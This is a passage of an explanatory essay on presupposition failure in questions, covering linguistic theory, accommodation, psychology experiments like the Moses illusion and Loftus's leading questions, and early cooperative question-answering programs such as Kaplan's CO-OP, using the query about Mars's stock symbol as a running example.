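# Questions that rest on a false belief: presupposition failure and working out what the asker wants

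## What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something that a sentence or question takes for granted rather than states or asks. Someone who asks "When did Sam quit smoking?" is asking for a date and assumes that Sam used to smoke. Usually such assumptions are true and nobody remarks on them. When one is false, philosophers and linguists call this presupposition failure, and a question with at least one false presupposition is called a false-premise question. The subject goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who discussed names that refer to nothing in 1892. Linguists began studying it seriously around 1970, and computer scientists encountered it soon afterwards, when they began building programs that answer questions in ordinary language.

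People often type false-premise questions into search engines. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) includes the query "What is the stock symbol for Mars candy?", taken from a collection of real searches. Mars is a private company, so it has no stock symbol, the short code under which a company's shares trade on an exchange. The person who typed the query presumably still wanted something, and views differ on how a good answerer should respond.

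### Words that carry assumptions

Linguists call a word or construction that carries a presupposition a trigger. Question words are triggers. "Who did Jane talk to?" asks which person Jane talked to, so it presupposes that she talked to someone. The word "the" presupposes that something fits the description that follows, and that only one thing does in the context. The query "when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac", also in Kim and colleagues' material, therefore presupposes that the Chinese zodiac has a year of the cat, which it does not. Factive verbs, such as "know", "realise" and "discover", presuppose that the clause after them is true, so "when was it discovered that the sun rotates" presupposes that the sun rotates. A possessive presupposes that the owner has the thing in question. For example, "what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean" presupposes that Ecuador has a flag.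 Change-of-state verbs, such as "stop" and "quit", presuppose that the earlier state held. *Presupposition*, a handout for linguistics students at Stanford (Potts, 2025), gives the example "Sam quit smoking", which asserts that Sam does not smoke now and presupposes that he did before.

A short question can carry several assumptions. The Mars query presupposes that a sweet maker called Mars exists, which is true, and, through "the", that it has a stock symbol, which is false. The asker probably assumes there is a symbol because they believe Mars sells shares to the public, though no word in the query expresses that belief. Replying only that no symbol exists denies the presupposition but leaves the asker to guess the reason. Adding that Mars is a private company corrects the underlying belief too.

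Some assumptions have no trigger. Simons (2010), in *Presupposing*, imagines the chair of a meeting who looks at a watch and announces that it is three o'clock. The remark makes sense only if the meeting is due to start at three, though the words don't mention a starting time. If the group had agreed on a quarter past, the sensible response would be to correct the chair, just as it would be if a trigger had carried the false assumption.

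### Why presuppositions survive "not" and "whether"

The best-known mark of a presupposition is that it survives changes to the sentence around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) illustrates this with the sentence "It's the knave that stole the tarts," which implies, among other things, that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. If the sentence is negated ("It isn't the knave that stole the tarts") or turned into a question ("Is it the knave that stole the tarts?"), it no longer implies that the knave did something illegal, but it still implies that somebody stole the tarts. Linguists say that the presupposition projects, meaning that a larger sentence built from the smaller one keeps it.

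There are two standard explanations. The older one, which descends from Frege, treats a presupposition as a condition that must hold for a sentence to be true or false at all. Negation only swaps true and false, so it has no effect on a sentence that is neither, and a sentence and its negation therefore share the same presupposition. The second comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who in the 1970s shifted attention from sentences to speakers. People discussing who stole the tarts already treat the theft as settled, and they continue to do so whether they accuse the knave, clear him or merely ask whether he did it.

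Projection has exceptions, so a trigger is good evidence of an assumption but not proof of one. "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts" does not commit the speaker to the existence of a knave, because the first half of the sentence raises it only as a possibility. Kim and colleagues give an example that matters for detecting assumptions automatically. The query "who does pip believe is estella's mother" contains a possessive, so a program that relies on triggers alone will flag "Estella has a mother" as the asker's assumption. But the possessive is part of a report of what Pip believes, and the asker need not share his belief.

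### "Hey, wait a minute"

An ordinary "no" does not challenge a presupposition. A listener who answers "Sam quit smoking" with "No, he didn't" denies that Sam quit but, as Potts points out, accepts that he smoked. To dispute that he smoked, the listener has to interrupt the conversation, for example with "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that Sam smoked!" Benny Shanon studied such interruptions in 1976, and linguists have since used them as a test for presuppositions, most prominently Kai von Fintel in 2004.

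Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, shows how the test separates what a sentence presupposes from what it asserts. If a friend says "I'm picking my guru up at the airport", it is natural to reply "Hey, I didn't know you had a guru", because the sentence presupposes the guru. It would be silly to reply "Hey, I didn't know you were going to the airport", because that is what the friend is asserting. Yablo treats passing the test as at best a sufficient condition, so a sentence that passes very likely carries the presupposition, but one that fails may carry it too. The Mars query passes easily, since a surprised listener might say "Wait a minute, I didn't know Mars had a stock symbol."

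The interruption makes sense because the speaker treated something as shared that the listener did not share. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation treat as accepted between them for the purposes of that conversation. In Stalnaker's definition, which Simons sets out, a proposition is common ground in a group when it is common belief among the members that they all accept it. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, possibly only for the sake of argument. A common belief is one that everybody holds, that everybody believes everybody holds, and so on without end. The proposition need not be true, and nobody has to believe it; two lawyers can argue a case on a supposition that both doubt. A presupposition also need not be in the common ground beforehand. When a stranger mentions "my dog", listeners rarely object, because they quietly add the proposition that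 the stranger has a dog to the common ground, a step known as accommodation.

### What a speaker only suggests

Presupposition is easy to confuse with implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker suggests without saying. "The knave stole most of the tarts" suggests that he left some. The speaker can withdraw that suggestion without awkwardness by adding "in fact, he stole them all". The sentence also presupposes that there is a knave, which is harder to withdraw. "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave" sounds like a blunder. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question also tends to remove implicatures but typically leaves presuppositions in place.

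The Mars query carries both a presupposition and an implicature. It suggests that the asker may be thinking of buying shares, but the asker could add "not that I want to buy any, it's for a crossword" without contradiction. Adding "not that Mars has a stock symbol" would contradict what the question takes for granted. The distinction is less clear in theory than in these examples, because several theorists have tried to derive some or all presuppositions from the same principles of sensible conversation that produce implicatures. Grice himself did so for "the".

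### Neither true nor false, or simply false?

Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether a statement is false when its presupposition fails. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false, because part of what the sentence claims is that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the existence of a king is a condition for using the phrase properly, not part of what the speaker asserts. On his view, a listener who objects that France has no king is pointing out that the question of truth or falsity does not arise, rather than contradicting the speaker. Strawson's later examples complicate the matter. In one, a seller tells a buyer that the lodger next door has offered twice the price, but there is no lodger. The buyer can properly answer "That's false", and it would be a weak defence for the seller to say that the statement was neither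 true nor false.

Recent experiments partly support both Russell and Strawson. In *Not so squeamish, Your Majesty*, Thalmann (2025) asked participants to judge sentences containing "the" on a scale with more options than true and false. When nothing fitted the description, participants judged the sentences as they judged plainly false ones, as Russell would expect. When more than one thing fitted, their judgements differed from those for both true and false sentences and varied more from one response to the next, which Thalmann reads as a sign of the unease that Strawson described. Neither theory predicts this difference, since each treats the two conditions alike.

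### The rule for questions

A question is neither true nor false, so it needs its own definition, which logicians base on its answers. A direct answer is a reply of the kind the question asks for, such as a name in reply to "who". Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, whose 1976 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* follows, describe it as a reply that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". It need not be correct. "Gerald Ford was the President of the USA in 1978" is a direct but wrong answer to the question of who held the office that year.

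A question Q presupposes a statement P if every direct answer to Q entails P. Belnap and Steel say that Q presupposes P if the truth of P is logically necessary for Q to have a true answer. The two definitions are equivalent, because an answer entails P exactly when it cannot be true without P.

Now suppose P is false. A statement that entails a falsehood cannot be true, so none of the answers A₁, A₂, and so on is true. For the Mars query, each answer has the form "The stock symbol for Mars is X", where X is a possible code, and so entails that Mars has a stock symbol. Mars has none, so no code is correct, and neither more research nor a better memory would help. This holds whether the answers are false or lack a truth value, so the dispute between Russell and Strawson can be left open where questions are concerned.

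Yes-or-no questions work in the same way. Both direct answers to "Was there a quorum at the meeting?", "yes" and "no", presuppose that the meeting happened. If it did not, the right reply is "The meeting did not take place". This is a corrective response, one that denies the false assumption instead of, or before, answering, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. Keenan and Hull (1973), in *The logical presuppositions of questions and answers*, reached a similar rule by treating a question and an answer together as a pair that can be true or false, and defining the question's presuppositions through those of its pairs. In their example, "Did it surprise the professors that every student passed?", both "yes" and "no" presuppose that every student passed.

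Entailment by every answer is not enough to make a statement a presupposition of a question, since every answer to any question entails that two and two make four. The computer scientist Kaplan therefore called the entailment condition necessary but not sufficient in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978); normally the negation of each answer should carry the presupposition too. The teaching notes *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* avoid this problem by counting only what every direct answer itself presupposes.

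The other qualification is that theorists disagree about what counts as a direct answer. Wiśniewski (2015), in *Semantics of Questions*, reports that opinions are divided on whether "Nobody" is a direct answer to "Who likes Mary?" or a correction of it. A theorist who accepts it as a direct answer has to give up the claim that the question presupposes that somebody likes Mary. For cases like this, Kaplan uses the term "presumption", meaning an assumption that all but one of the direct answers entail. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" carries the presumption that Sandy sat them, because "Yes" entails it but "No" is literally true even if Sandy never did. When a presumption fails, the one direct answer that is still true is likely to mislead.

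### Belief, request and purpose

Kaplan argues that in a cooperative conversation, an asker must leave the answerer a choice of direct answers that might be correct, as far as the asker knows. Someone who believed a question's presupposition was false would know that no direct answer could be correct, and so would have no reason to ask. The answerer may therefore infer that the asker does not believe the presupposition is false, and will usually suppose that the asker believes it is true. In the Mars query, the answerer would infer that the asker thinks Mars has a stock symbol.

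That inference depends on the speaker's good faith. A parent who asks "Where did you hide the cookies you stole?" may only suspect a theft, but any direct answer from the child would be a confession. Potts mentions spam emails that read "Confirm your eBay transaction", whose senders know there may be no transaction and hope the reader will assume there is one.

The information a person requests is separate from the belief their question rests on. The philosopher John Searle classed asking as a kind of requesting. He distinguished real questions, in which the speaker requests information, from exam questions, in which the speaker requests that the hearer display knowledge. In the Mars query, the person requests a short string of letters. An answerer can tell this from the words alone, without any theory of why the person wants the string.

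The hardest thing to recover is the asker's underlying goal, which is what they want to achieve with the answer rather than the information they literally request. Someone looking for Mars's stock symbol may want to buy shares in the company, or in any large maker of sweets. They may be filling in a column of a spreadsheet, or settling an argument about whether Mars is listed at all. Each goal fits the same question and the same false belief that Mars is listed, but calls for a different reply. An investor interested in any large sweet maker could use other companies' symbols, while the person with the spreadsheet needs to know that the cell should stay empty. Kaplan complained in 1978 of programs that gave narrow, precise replies and ignored "the larger goals and beliefs of the questioner".

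### Four replies to the Mars query

An answerer asked "What is the stock symbol for Mars candy?" might invent a plausible code of three or four letters, which would have the form of a direct answer. They could instead reply "There is no stock symbol for Mars candy", the correction that Kim and colleagues recommend, and perhaps explain that the company is private. They could also follow that correction with the names and symbols of confectionery companies that are listed. This would answer a repaired question, the nearest well-founded question that would serve the asker's goal, here something like "Which makers of sweets can I buy shares in?" Or, before answering, they could ask a clarifying question, such as "What do you need it for?", to settle what the asker meant or wanted.

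People who think an answerer should go along with the asker's assumption have to choose the invented symbol, because no real one exists. Those who think a false assumption should be corrected first favour the plain denial. Those who think the answerer should work out the goal behind the question and answer a better one favour the correction with listed companies attached. Those who think the asker, rather than the answerer, should say what the question was for favour asking "What do you need it for?"

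## The view that an answerer should go along with the assumption

The case for going along with an asker's assumptions starts from how well this works in everyday conversation. The philosophers and linguists who described accommodation were mostly thinking of remarks such as a stranger's mention of "my dog". People accommodate remarks like that constantly and usually come to no harm. Going along with an assumption looks foolish, though, when it means inventing a stock symbol for Mars.

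### Lewis's rule

The philosopher David Lewis named this process and gave a rule for it in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He noticed that listeners seldom reject a remark merely because it requires a presupposition they don't yet share, since they tend to adopt the presupposition as soon as the remark requires it. Under his rule, if someone says something at time t that requires presupposition P, and nobody was presupposing P just before t, then P comes into existence at t, other things being equal and "within certain limits".

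Kissine and Pantazi's *Pragmatic Accommodation* (2021) illustrates the rule with a colleague who arrives late at a meeting and says, "I'm awfully sorry, my car wouldn't start this morning." The listener does not know that this colleague has a car, and many staff at their university, in a big European city, do not have one. P is the proposition that the speaker owns a car. It is not in the common ground just before t, but the words "my car" require it, so at t both people begin to treat it as settled, and the excuse makes sense. The listener may suspect that the colleague overslept, but will probably not question whether the car exists. If the colleague had blamed a camel that wouldn't wake up, the listener would probably not have added the camel to the common ground.

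Lewis uses the "score" of a conversation to mean whatever determines which remarks are acceptable at that point, including what the parties presuppose and which cat they mean by "the cat". When someone says something that would be acceptable only if the score were different, the score usually changes to make the remark acceptable. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules and the count stays at three.

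According to Lewis, the presupposition P comes into existence "provided that nobody objects", and any listener can prevent it by saying, in his example, "But France has three kings!" He also warned speakers against relying too heavily on accommodation. In one of his monologues, "the cat" refers to a cat in the room, then to one in New Zealand, then to the first cat again. A listener can follow this, but with some effort. Lewis described what tends to happen when nobody objects, which leaves open when a listener ought to object.

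### Why listeners adjust quietly

A presupposition that tells the listener something new, as "my car" does, is called an informative presupposition. It looks like a counterexample to the idea that presuppositions belong to the common ground, because the colleague may know that the listener has never heard of the car. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, and von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, reply that P has to be common ground when the listener accepts or rejects the remark, slightly after the speaker makes it. For example, to understand "I saw an interesting movie last night", a listener must know who is speaking, which nobody could have known before she spoke.

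Stalnaker also shows how P can become common belief so quickly. If it is common belief that the speaker thinks P is common belief, and the listener believes P, then P is common belief. The first condition holds in the example because both people heard the remark, know that "my car" requires the speaker to own a car, and expect her to talk appropriately. The conclusion also depends on the listener believing that she owns a car, which the listener does because people normally know whether they own one.

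Von Fintel describes accommodation as adjusting the context "quietly and without fuss", and he gives two reasons why listeners do it. They may have no opinion about the presupposition, assume that the speaker knows, and trust her. Or they may let it pass because it is irrelevant to their concerns and they want the conversation to run smoothly. He also borrows the philosopher Richmond Thomason's comparison of accommodation to opening a door for someone. The listener sees what the speaker is trying to do and removes an obstacle. Treating the presupposition as settled takes almost no effort and does settle it for the purposes of the conversation, whereas pretending that a flat tyre is sound does not repair it.

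Listeners do not always go along with an assumption, even when they trust the speaker. In von Fintel's best-known example, a daughter tells her father that "my fiancé and I" are about to move to Seattle, as if she had merely forgotten to mention the engagement. She knows whether she is engaged, but her father is unlikely to let the fiancé pass without comment. García-Carpintero (2014) makes a similar point in *Accommodating Presuppositions* about a speaker who misses a meeting to collect "my sister" from the airport. If she had said "my lover", her listeners might well have objected that they did not know she had one. Organisations sometimes exploit people's reluctance to object. A school that writes "We regret that children cannot accompany their parents to the commencement exercises" is announcing a ban while appearing only to express regret about it.

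Going along is therefore most reasonable when the speaker is in a position to know, the content is uncontroversial and nothing important depends on it. The listener must also be able to work out what to add. Kissine and Pantazi describe research by Judith Tonhauser and colleagues, who asked speakers of Guarani, a South American language, about a woman on a bus who tells a stranger "Our bus driver is eating empanadas too." The speakers accepted the remark if the stranger was eating empanadas, but not if she was eating a hamburger. The driver's lunch is uncontroversial in either case, but "too" refers back to someone else eating empanadas, and a stranger eating a hamburger can't tell who that is.

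These limits also matter for the theory, because critics have long complained that accommodation can explain away any counterexample. Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, argues that Stalnaker's followers still lack a clear, non-circular way to check their predictions in controversial cases. This objection applies less to the practical advice, which relies on whether the speaker knows, whether the listener minds and whether anything depends on P. People can often judge all three without a theory.

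### The man with the martini

The colleague's listener comes to believe that the car exists, but an answerer who spots a false assumption knows that P is false. Stalnaker's account still covers this answerer, because it defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which does not require belief. Scientists accept simplifications, courts presume innocence, and planners work through emergencies that they do not expect. A listener can likewise accept a falsehood for the length of a conversation while still disbelieving it.

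Stalnaker gives one example that supports correcting a false assumption and one that supports going along with it. In the first, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks "how old is he?" Bob can say "it's a girl", or he can answer "She is ten months old" and leave Alice to adjust. Stalnaker calls correction the most straightforward response. In the second, Alice remarks that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may sensibly accept the martini for now, because Alice mentioned it only to pick the man out and a correction would distract from what she is telling him.

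The martini example comes from Keith Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966). Someone at a party sees an interesting-looking person holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the description still picks out a particular man, and anyone who knows him can supply his name. This is the best example for the view that an answerer should go along with the assumption, because it involves a real question, a presupposition the answerer knows is false, and an asker who gets exactly what they wanted.

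Donnellan then has the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union ask the same question, having just heard that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. The chairman has nobody in mind and wants to identify whoever fits the description. If nobody is drinking a martini, his question has no straightforward answer. Donnellan calls the partygoer's use of the description referential and the chairman's attributive. He draws the same distinction for orders. Someone who says "Bring me the book on the table" may be content with a book lying beside the table, if that is the one they meant. If they say it because they have heard that somebody has put a book on their prize antique table, only a book on that table will do.

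Some philosophers deny that the partygoer's description can be literally true of a man drinking water. On Russell's analysis, "The man drinking a martini is a philosopher" is false if the only candidate is drinking water. Stalnaker points out that this matters little in practice, because a listener who believes the remark still comes to believe something true about the right man. Yablo calls presupposition failure catastrophic when the speaker ends up saying nothing true or false, and on Donnellan's account the partygoer's mistake is not catastrophic.

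The asker may not hold the false belief that the question assumes. García-Carpintero discusses another of Donnellan's cases, in which a conspirator asks a usurper's servants, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" The conspirator does not believe the usurper is king, but uses the title because the servants will know who is meant. A servant who replied that the man was no true king would be correcting a belief the conspirator does not hold.

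### When the asker knows less than the answerer

Most of these examples work because the speaker knows at least as much as the listener about what is presupposed, as the colleague does about her own car, or because the mistake makes no difference. But people usually ask factual questions because they know less than the person they are asking. Whoever typed the Mars query was no authority on whether Mars has a stock symbol, and an answerer who knows that Mars is private cannot hold the belief that Stalnaker's inference needs. Von Fintel accepts a similar limit, since he thinks accommodation is unlikely if everyone in a conversation already takes P to be false. The Mars query is more awkward because only the answerer knows that the assumption is false.

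Some presuppositions of questions concern things that the asker knows best. In a real example that García-Carpintero takes from the linguist Barbara Abbott, someone asks a listener to bring back "the big bag of potato chips that I left on the bed". The listener did not know there was a bag on the bed, but now has every reason to believe it. Similarly, nobody should demand proof of ownership from a motorist who asks where to get "my car" repaired. A question can also combine this kind of presupposition with a false one. If someone asks "How do I buy Mars shares for my daughter?", the answerer should accept that the asker has a daughter, but not that Mars shares are for sale to the public.

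An answerer can accept a false assumption without making it true. Lewis describes some facts that people can change by speaking, as when a person with the right authority names a ship or permits something that was forbidden. A stock listing is more like the count in a baseball game, because talking as if a company were listed on an exchange does not list it. Two people can agree to treat Mars as a listed company, but the query still has no true answer. The partygoer's question does have one, because the man exists and has a name, whatever he is drinking.

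The Mars query resembles the teetotal chairman's question because the asker has no particular string of letters in mind and wants whichever one fits the description. The asker also calls the company "Mars candy" when its name is Mars, Incorporated, but an answerer can safely ignore this small error because the phrase still identifies the right firm.

Judging that a mistake doesn't matter can be hard too. At Donnellan's party, the answerer can see the man and guess that the asker wants an introduction. But if the asker is looking for someone sober enough to drive them home, the most useful thing the answerer could mention is that the man is drinking water. Letting an assumption pass as irrelevant therefore requires guessing the asker's goal. This is usually easy at a party, but harder with a one-line search query, which gives much less information about what the asker wants.

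### The Moses illusion

Bob notices Alice's mistake and decides that it does not matter, but people often go along with a false assumption because they have not noticed it. Language models do this too, though psychologists first documented it in people. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answered "two", although they knew that in the Bible Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

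*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) reports that participants in the first experiment missed the wrong name 52.3 per cent of the time on average, when a computer showed questions one at a time for five seconds each. The researchers checked that participants knew the relevant facts, so ignorance does not explain the figure, though it rests on only four distorted questions. In the second experiment, participants read statements in a printed booklet instead and judged them true or false, and the rate fell to 26.5 per cent. The change from screen to paper may have contributed to this drop, as well as the change from questions to statements. When the researchers later put questions in a booklet, participants missed 35.8 per cent of the original distortions, which makes the gap between questions and statements much smaller.

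Warning people helps only partly. In 1991 experiments that Büttner also summarises, Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit told some participants to watch for distortions, and these participants still missed between 24 and 35 per cent of them, depending on the experiment. In a Dutch study from 1997, participants missed 18.3 per cent when the instructions stressed accuracy and 32.9 per cent when the instructions balanced accuracy against speed.

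Someone who notices the slip and answers "two" to be helpful gives the same reply as someone who never noticed it. An asker who really believes that Moses built the Ark cannot tell which happened, and learns nothing about the mistake. Stalnaker's defence of going along assumes that the listener has recognised the false presupposition and decided that it is irrelevant. The experiments suggest that an answerer who habitually goes along will often skip that decision.

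A defender can reply that "two" is a good answer. The Ark identifies the story, much as the martini glass identifies the man, and the asker wanted to know how many animals of each kind went aboard. The defender can add that in Reder and Kusbit's experiments, participants who had to watch for distortions were slower and less accurate than those who only had to answer the gist of the question. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, printed questions in a font that was either easy or difficult to read. The difficult font made people less likely to answer the Moses question wrongly, but also less likely to answer undistorted questions correctly. If most questions are sound, an answerer who reads each one with suspicion may do worse overall.

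That reply works for the Moses question because the number of animals is the same whoever built the Ark. It does not help with the Mars query, where correcting the false assumption leaves no stock symbol to report.

### The barn that was not there

In the Moses experiments, people already knew the truth. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus (1975) studied people whose knowledge was less secure because they had seen an event only once and briefly. She showed 150 students a short video of a car accident, then asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going on a country road "when it passed the barn". She asked the other half the same question without mentioning a barn. There was no barn in the video. A week later, she asked all the students whether they had seen a barn. Of those whose earlier question had presupposed one, 17.3 per cent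 said yes, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others.

The students might have just remembered the word "barn", so Loftus ran another experiment to separate the effect of presupposing a thing from the effect of mentioning it. Another 150 students, in three groups of 50, watched a film of a car hitting a pram, and all answered 40 filler questions. For one group, Loftus added five questions that presupposed things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" For another, she added five that merely asked about the same things, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A week later, she asked everyone the direct questions.

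| Earlier questions | Average share who later said they had seen the absent thing |
|---|---|
| Fillers only | 8.4% |
| Fillers and direct questions | 15.6% |
| Fillers and questions with false presuppositions | 29.2% |

Merely mentioning the thing therefore accounts for about 7 of the 21 percentage points between the top and bottom rows. The other 14 or so appeared only when the question took the thing for granted. Loftus suggests that people answering such a question picture the scene with the presupposed object in it and later remember what they pictured.

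Kissine and Pantazi take these results as a challenge to Stalnaker. On his account a listener can accept P for the conversation without believing it, but many of Loftus's students seem to have gone from accepting P to believing it without noticing. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns later found a similar effect. They showed people slides of a car stopping at either a stop sign or a yield sign, then asked a question that presupposed one of the two signs. Later, 75 per cent of participants recognised the slide they had seen if the question had presupposed the right sign, but only 41 per cent did if it had presupposed the wrong one. In a related experiment, the researchers told participants afterwards that the question might have assumed the wrong sign. Even then, only 12 per cent of the misled group could correctly say both which sign they had seen and which one the question had assumed.

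Defenders reply that more than four in five of the students whose question presupposed a barn did not later report one. They add that going along helps when the presupposition is true. In another of the 1975 experiments, the film did contain a stop sign, and 53 per cent of those whose question presupposed it later reported seeing it, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. The students also had good reason to trust the questionnaire, since its writer had presumably studied the film. By von Fintel's standard, they were right to go along, and the questioner was at fault for taking advantage of their trust. Kissine and Pantazi themselves conclude that people expect others to talk rationally, and that this expectation is sometimes strong enough to make them revise their own beliefs.

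The last two replies explain the students' behaviour but give little help to an answerer who knows the assumption is false. Loftus measured the effect on the people answering, and someone who is sure that Mars is private will probably not forget it because of one query. The asker is more likely to be misled. If the answerer replies "The stock symbol for Mars is" and adds some letters, the reply carries the same false presupposition as the question, but it comes from the person who is supposed to know. The asker has no reason to doubt it and good reason to trust the source, and von Fintel expects people to accommodate under those conditions. Kaplan had argued a year before Lewis's paper that even an answerer's silence about a false assumption confirms it.

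An answerer can also rely on the asker to accommodate. When Bob says "She is ten months old", Alice will quietly adjust, because he is the baby's father and she has only just met the child. She learns the baby's age and drops her false belief without Bob having to point out her mistake. An answerer can correct an error this way whenever the question still has a true answer without the error. The Mars query has no such answer, so the answerer has to tell the asker that there is no symbol.

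## The view that a false assumption should be corrected first

A request for Mars's stock symbol has no true direct answer, so an answerer who refuses to invent a symbol has to say that there isn't one. Kaplan argued more broadly that an answerer who notices a false assumption should correct it even when a true direct answer is available, because that answer can leave the false belief in place.

He holds that an asker must leave the answerer a choice of answers, and he applies this principle to the question "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" The question presupposes that the banquet served hard liquor. Someone who thought the banquet was dry would already know that the answer was zero and would have no reason to ask. So we can infer from the question that the asker believes hard liquor was served, even though one direct answer, "Zero", would be true at a dry banquet.

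Kaplan classes the assumption that the banquet served hard liquor as a presumption, not a presupposition, because the answer "Zero" does not entail it. An honest answerer can hardly overlook a failed presupposition, since any direct answer would be false. A failed presumption is easier to miss because the answerer can still give a true reply of the right form and think that is enough.

Kaplan's example is the question "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?", asked when no department sells knives. "None" is true, but it suggests that some departments sell knives but not sharpeners. Kaplan prefers "No departments sell knives", which corrects the mistake and also answers the original question, since it implies that no department sells both.

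### The course that nobody failed

In Kaplan's best-known illustration, a user questions a university's database about a course called CIS500. The user asks which students got an F in spring 1977, and the program returns "Nil", meaning an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed and how many people passed, and the program answers "No" and "Zero". The user finally thinks to ask whether the university gave the course that term, and the program answers "No".

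All four replies are true, but after the first two the user could reasonably believe that the whole class passed. Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker (1992) retell the story in *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* with the questions in a different order. Their student first learns that no one passed the course, and may conclude that it is very hard. A user who doesn't know that the course was not offered could therefore think it easy or nearly impossible, depending on which question they ask first.

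Kaplan calls this kind of narrow, literal answering "stonewalling". He thought it especially harmful in programs that accept ordinary English, because people who can type questions as they would say them expect the program to follow the conventions of conversation. They also often don't know what the database contains, so their questions frequently rest on mistakes.

### How CO-OP found the mistake

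Kaplan built a program called CO-OP to show that a computer could correct such mistakes. It used a standard database and a dictionary, with no separate store of facts about any subject. He reasoned that a program could infer many of a question's presumptions from its wording, without understanding the subject.

He explains the method with "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" CO-OP first turns the question into a graph, in which each point stands for a set of things the user has mentioned and each line joins two points to show a relation between those sets. This question has four points in a row, for students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The lines show that students got Fs, the Fs were in courses, and the courses were in Linguistics.

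CO-OP then runs the whole query against the database. If it finds any students, it lists them with their courses and checks nothing further, because a student with an F in a linguistics course can exist only if there are students, Fs and linguistics courses. Questions that have answers therefore take no longer than they would in an ordinary program.

If the list is empty, CO-OP looks for the reason by running each connected subgraph, meaning any group of points that the lines join without a gap, as a smaller query. The linguistics question has nine of these besides the full graph: the four single points, three pairs such as "Linguistics courses", and two groups of three such as "Fs in Linguistics courses". Each represents something the user presumed to exist.

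Suppose the database contains students, Fs and courses in other subjects, but no linguistics courses. Two of the nine smaller queries, "Linguistics courses" and "Fs in Linguistics courses", then return nothing. The second fails only because the first does, so CO-OP reports the failure of the smaller query by replying "I don't know of any linguistics courses." Like the reply about knives, this entails the direct answer "None" and explains it.

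Reporting the smallest failure keeps the correction short, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Gaasterland and colleagues describe a 1981 analysis by Janas of queries made of several conditions. A query with n conditions has 2ⁿ − 2 smaller combinations, not counting the empty one, which is 14 for four conditions and 1,022 for ten. Ignoring unconnected combinations usually reduces the number a good deal, though in the worst case it still grows exponentially. Gaasterland and colleagues point out that the extra work may be worthwhile, because a user who knows which part failed will not ask more questions that are bound to fail.

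Kaplan tried CO-OP on a database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado used to keep track of projects and their sponsors. In his sample session, the head of a computer science department hopes to find money for research on mass storage and asks who sponsors active projects in that area. CO-OP replies, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage," so the department head doesn't have to wonder whether such projects exist without sponsors.

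The method detects only one kind of mistake, the belief that something exists when the database has no record of it. Later in the session the department head asks "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?", which presupposes that there is only one. There are several, and CO-OP lists them all without comment. Kaplan was content with this, and it serves the user better than objecting to the assumption would.

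Other presumptions depend on knowledge that the question's wording doesn't supply. Gaasterland and colleagues give the example "Did it rain yesterday?" A program could helpfully answer "No, there were no clouds yesterday", but only if it had the information that rain comes from clouds and a way to determine that this explanation was worth giving.

### True answers to askers who have made no mistake

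*Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) extended the duty to prevent misunderstandings to cases where nothing in the question suggests a false belief. It started from Grice's maxim of quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Joshi had proposed a stricter version, in which a speaker who plans to say something that may imply a falsehood to the hearer should add whatever is needed to block that conclusion.

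Their first example is "Is Sam an associate professor?" Sam is one, but he doesn't have tenure, though most associate professors do. A plain "Yes" is true, and it invites the asker to reason as follows:

- Most people with property B have property F. (Most associate professors have tenure.)
- Sam has property B.
- Nothing the asker knows suggests that Sam is an exception.
- So Sam has property F.

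The answerer knows the conclusion is false and can predict that the asker will draw it, so the better reply is "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure." The asker may never have thought about Sam's tenure before, in which case a plain "Yes" would have created the false belief.

In another example, a new user asks how to leave an email program. Pressing the return key will work because the user has read all the messages they selected. But a user who is told only this will probably try it next time with messages still unread, when the correct command is QUIT. The answerer should therefore mention both methods and explain when pressing return works.

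In a harder case, a student asks near the end of term whether they can still drop a course. "No" is correct, but people expect an expert to mention any other way out, so "No" alone implies that there is none. Joshi and colleagues suggest answering "No, but you can take an incomplete" and adding that the student can ask for more time to finish the work. To give this reply, the expert has to recognise that the student is doing badly and wants to escape the consequences, which goes beyond correcting a belief.

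Almost any sentence could lead someone to a false conclusion, so a duty to block every false conclusion would never end. Joshi and colleagues limit the duty to conclusions that the answerer can recognise as false from the knowledge used to answer the question. This works well for CIS500, because a program that looks up the grades must also look up the course, and will find that it did not run. It works less well for Sam, because nobody needs to check his tenure to confirm his job title. Joshi and colleagues say only that tenure may already be part of the context, and they acknowledge that they still have to define the limit more precisely.

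Corrections can mislead in the same way. Someone who hears only that Mars has no stock symbol might conclude that the company has closed, or that a larger one has bought it.

### From databases to search engines

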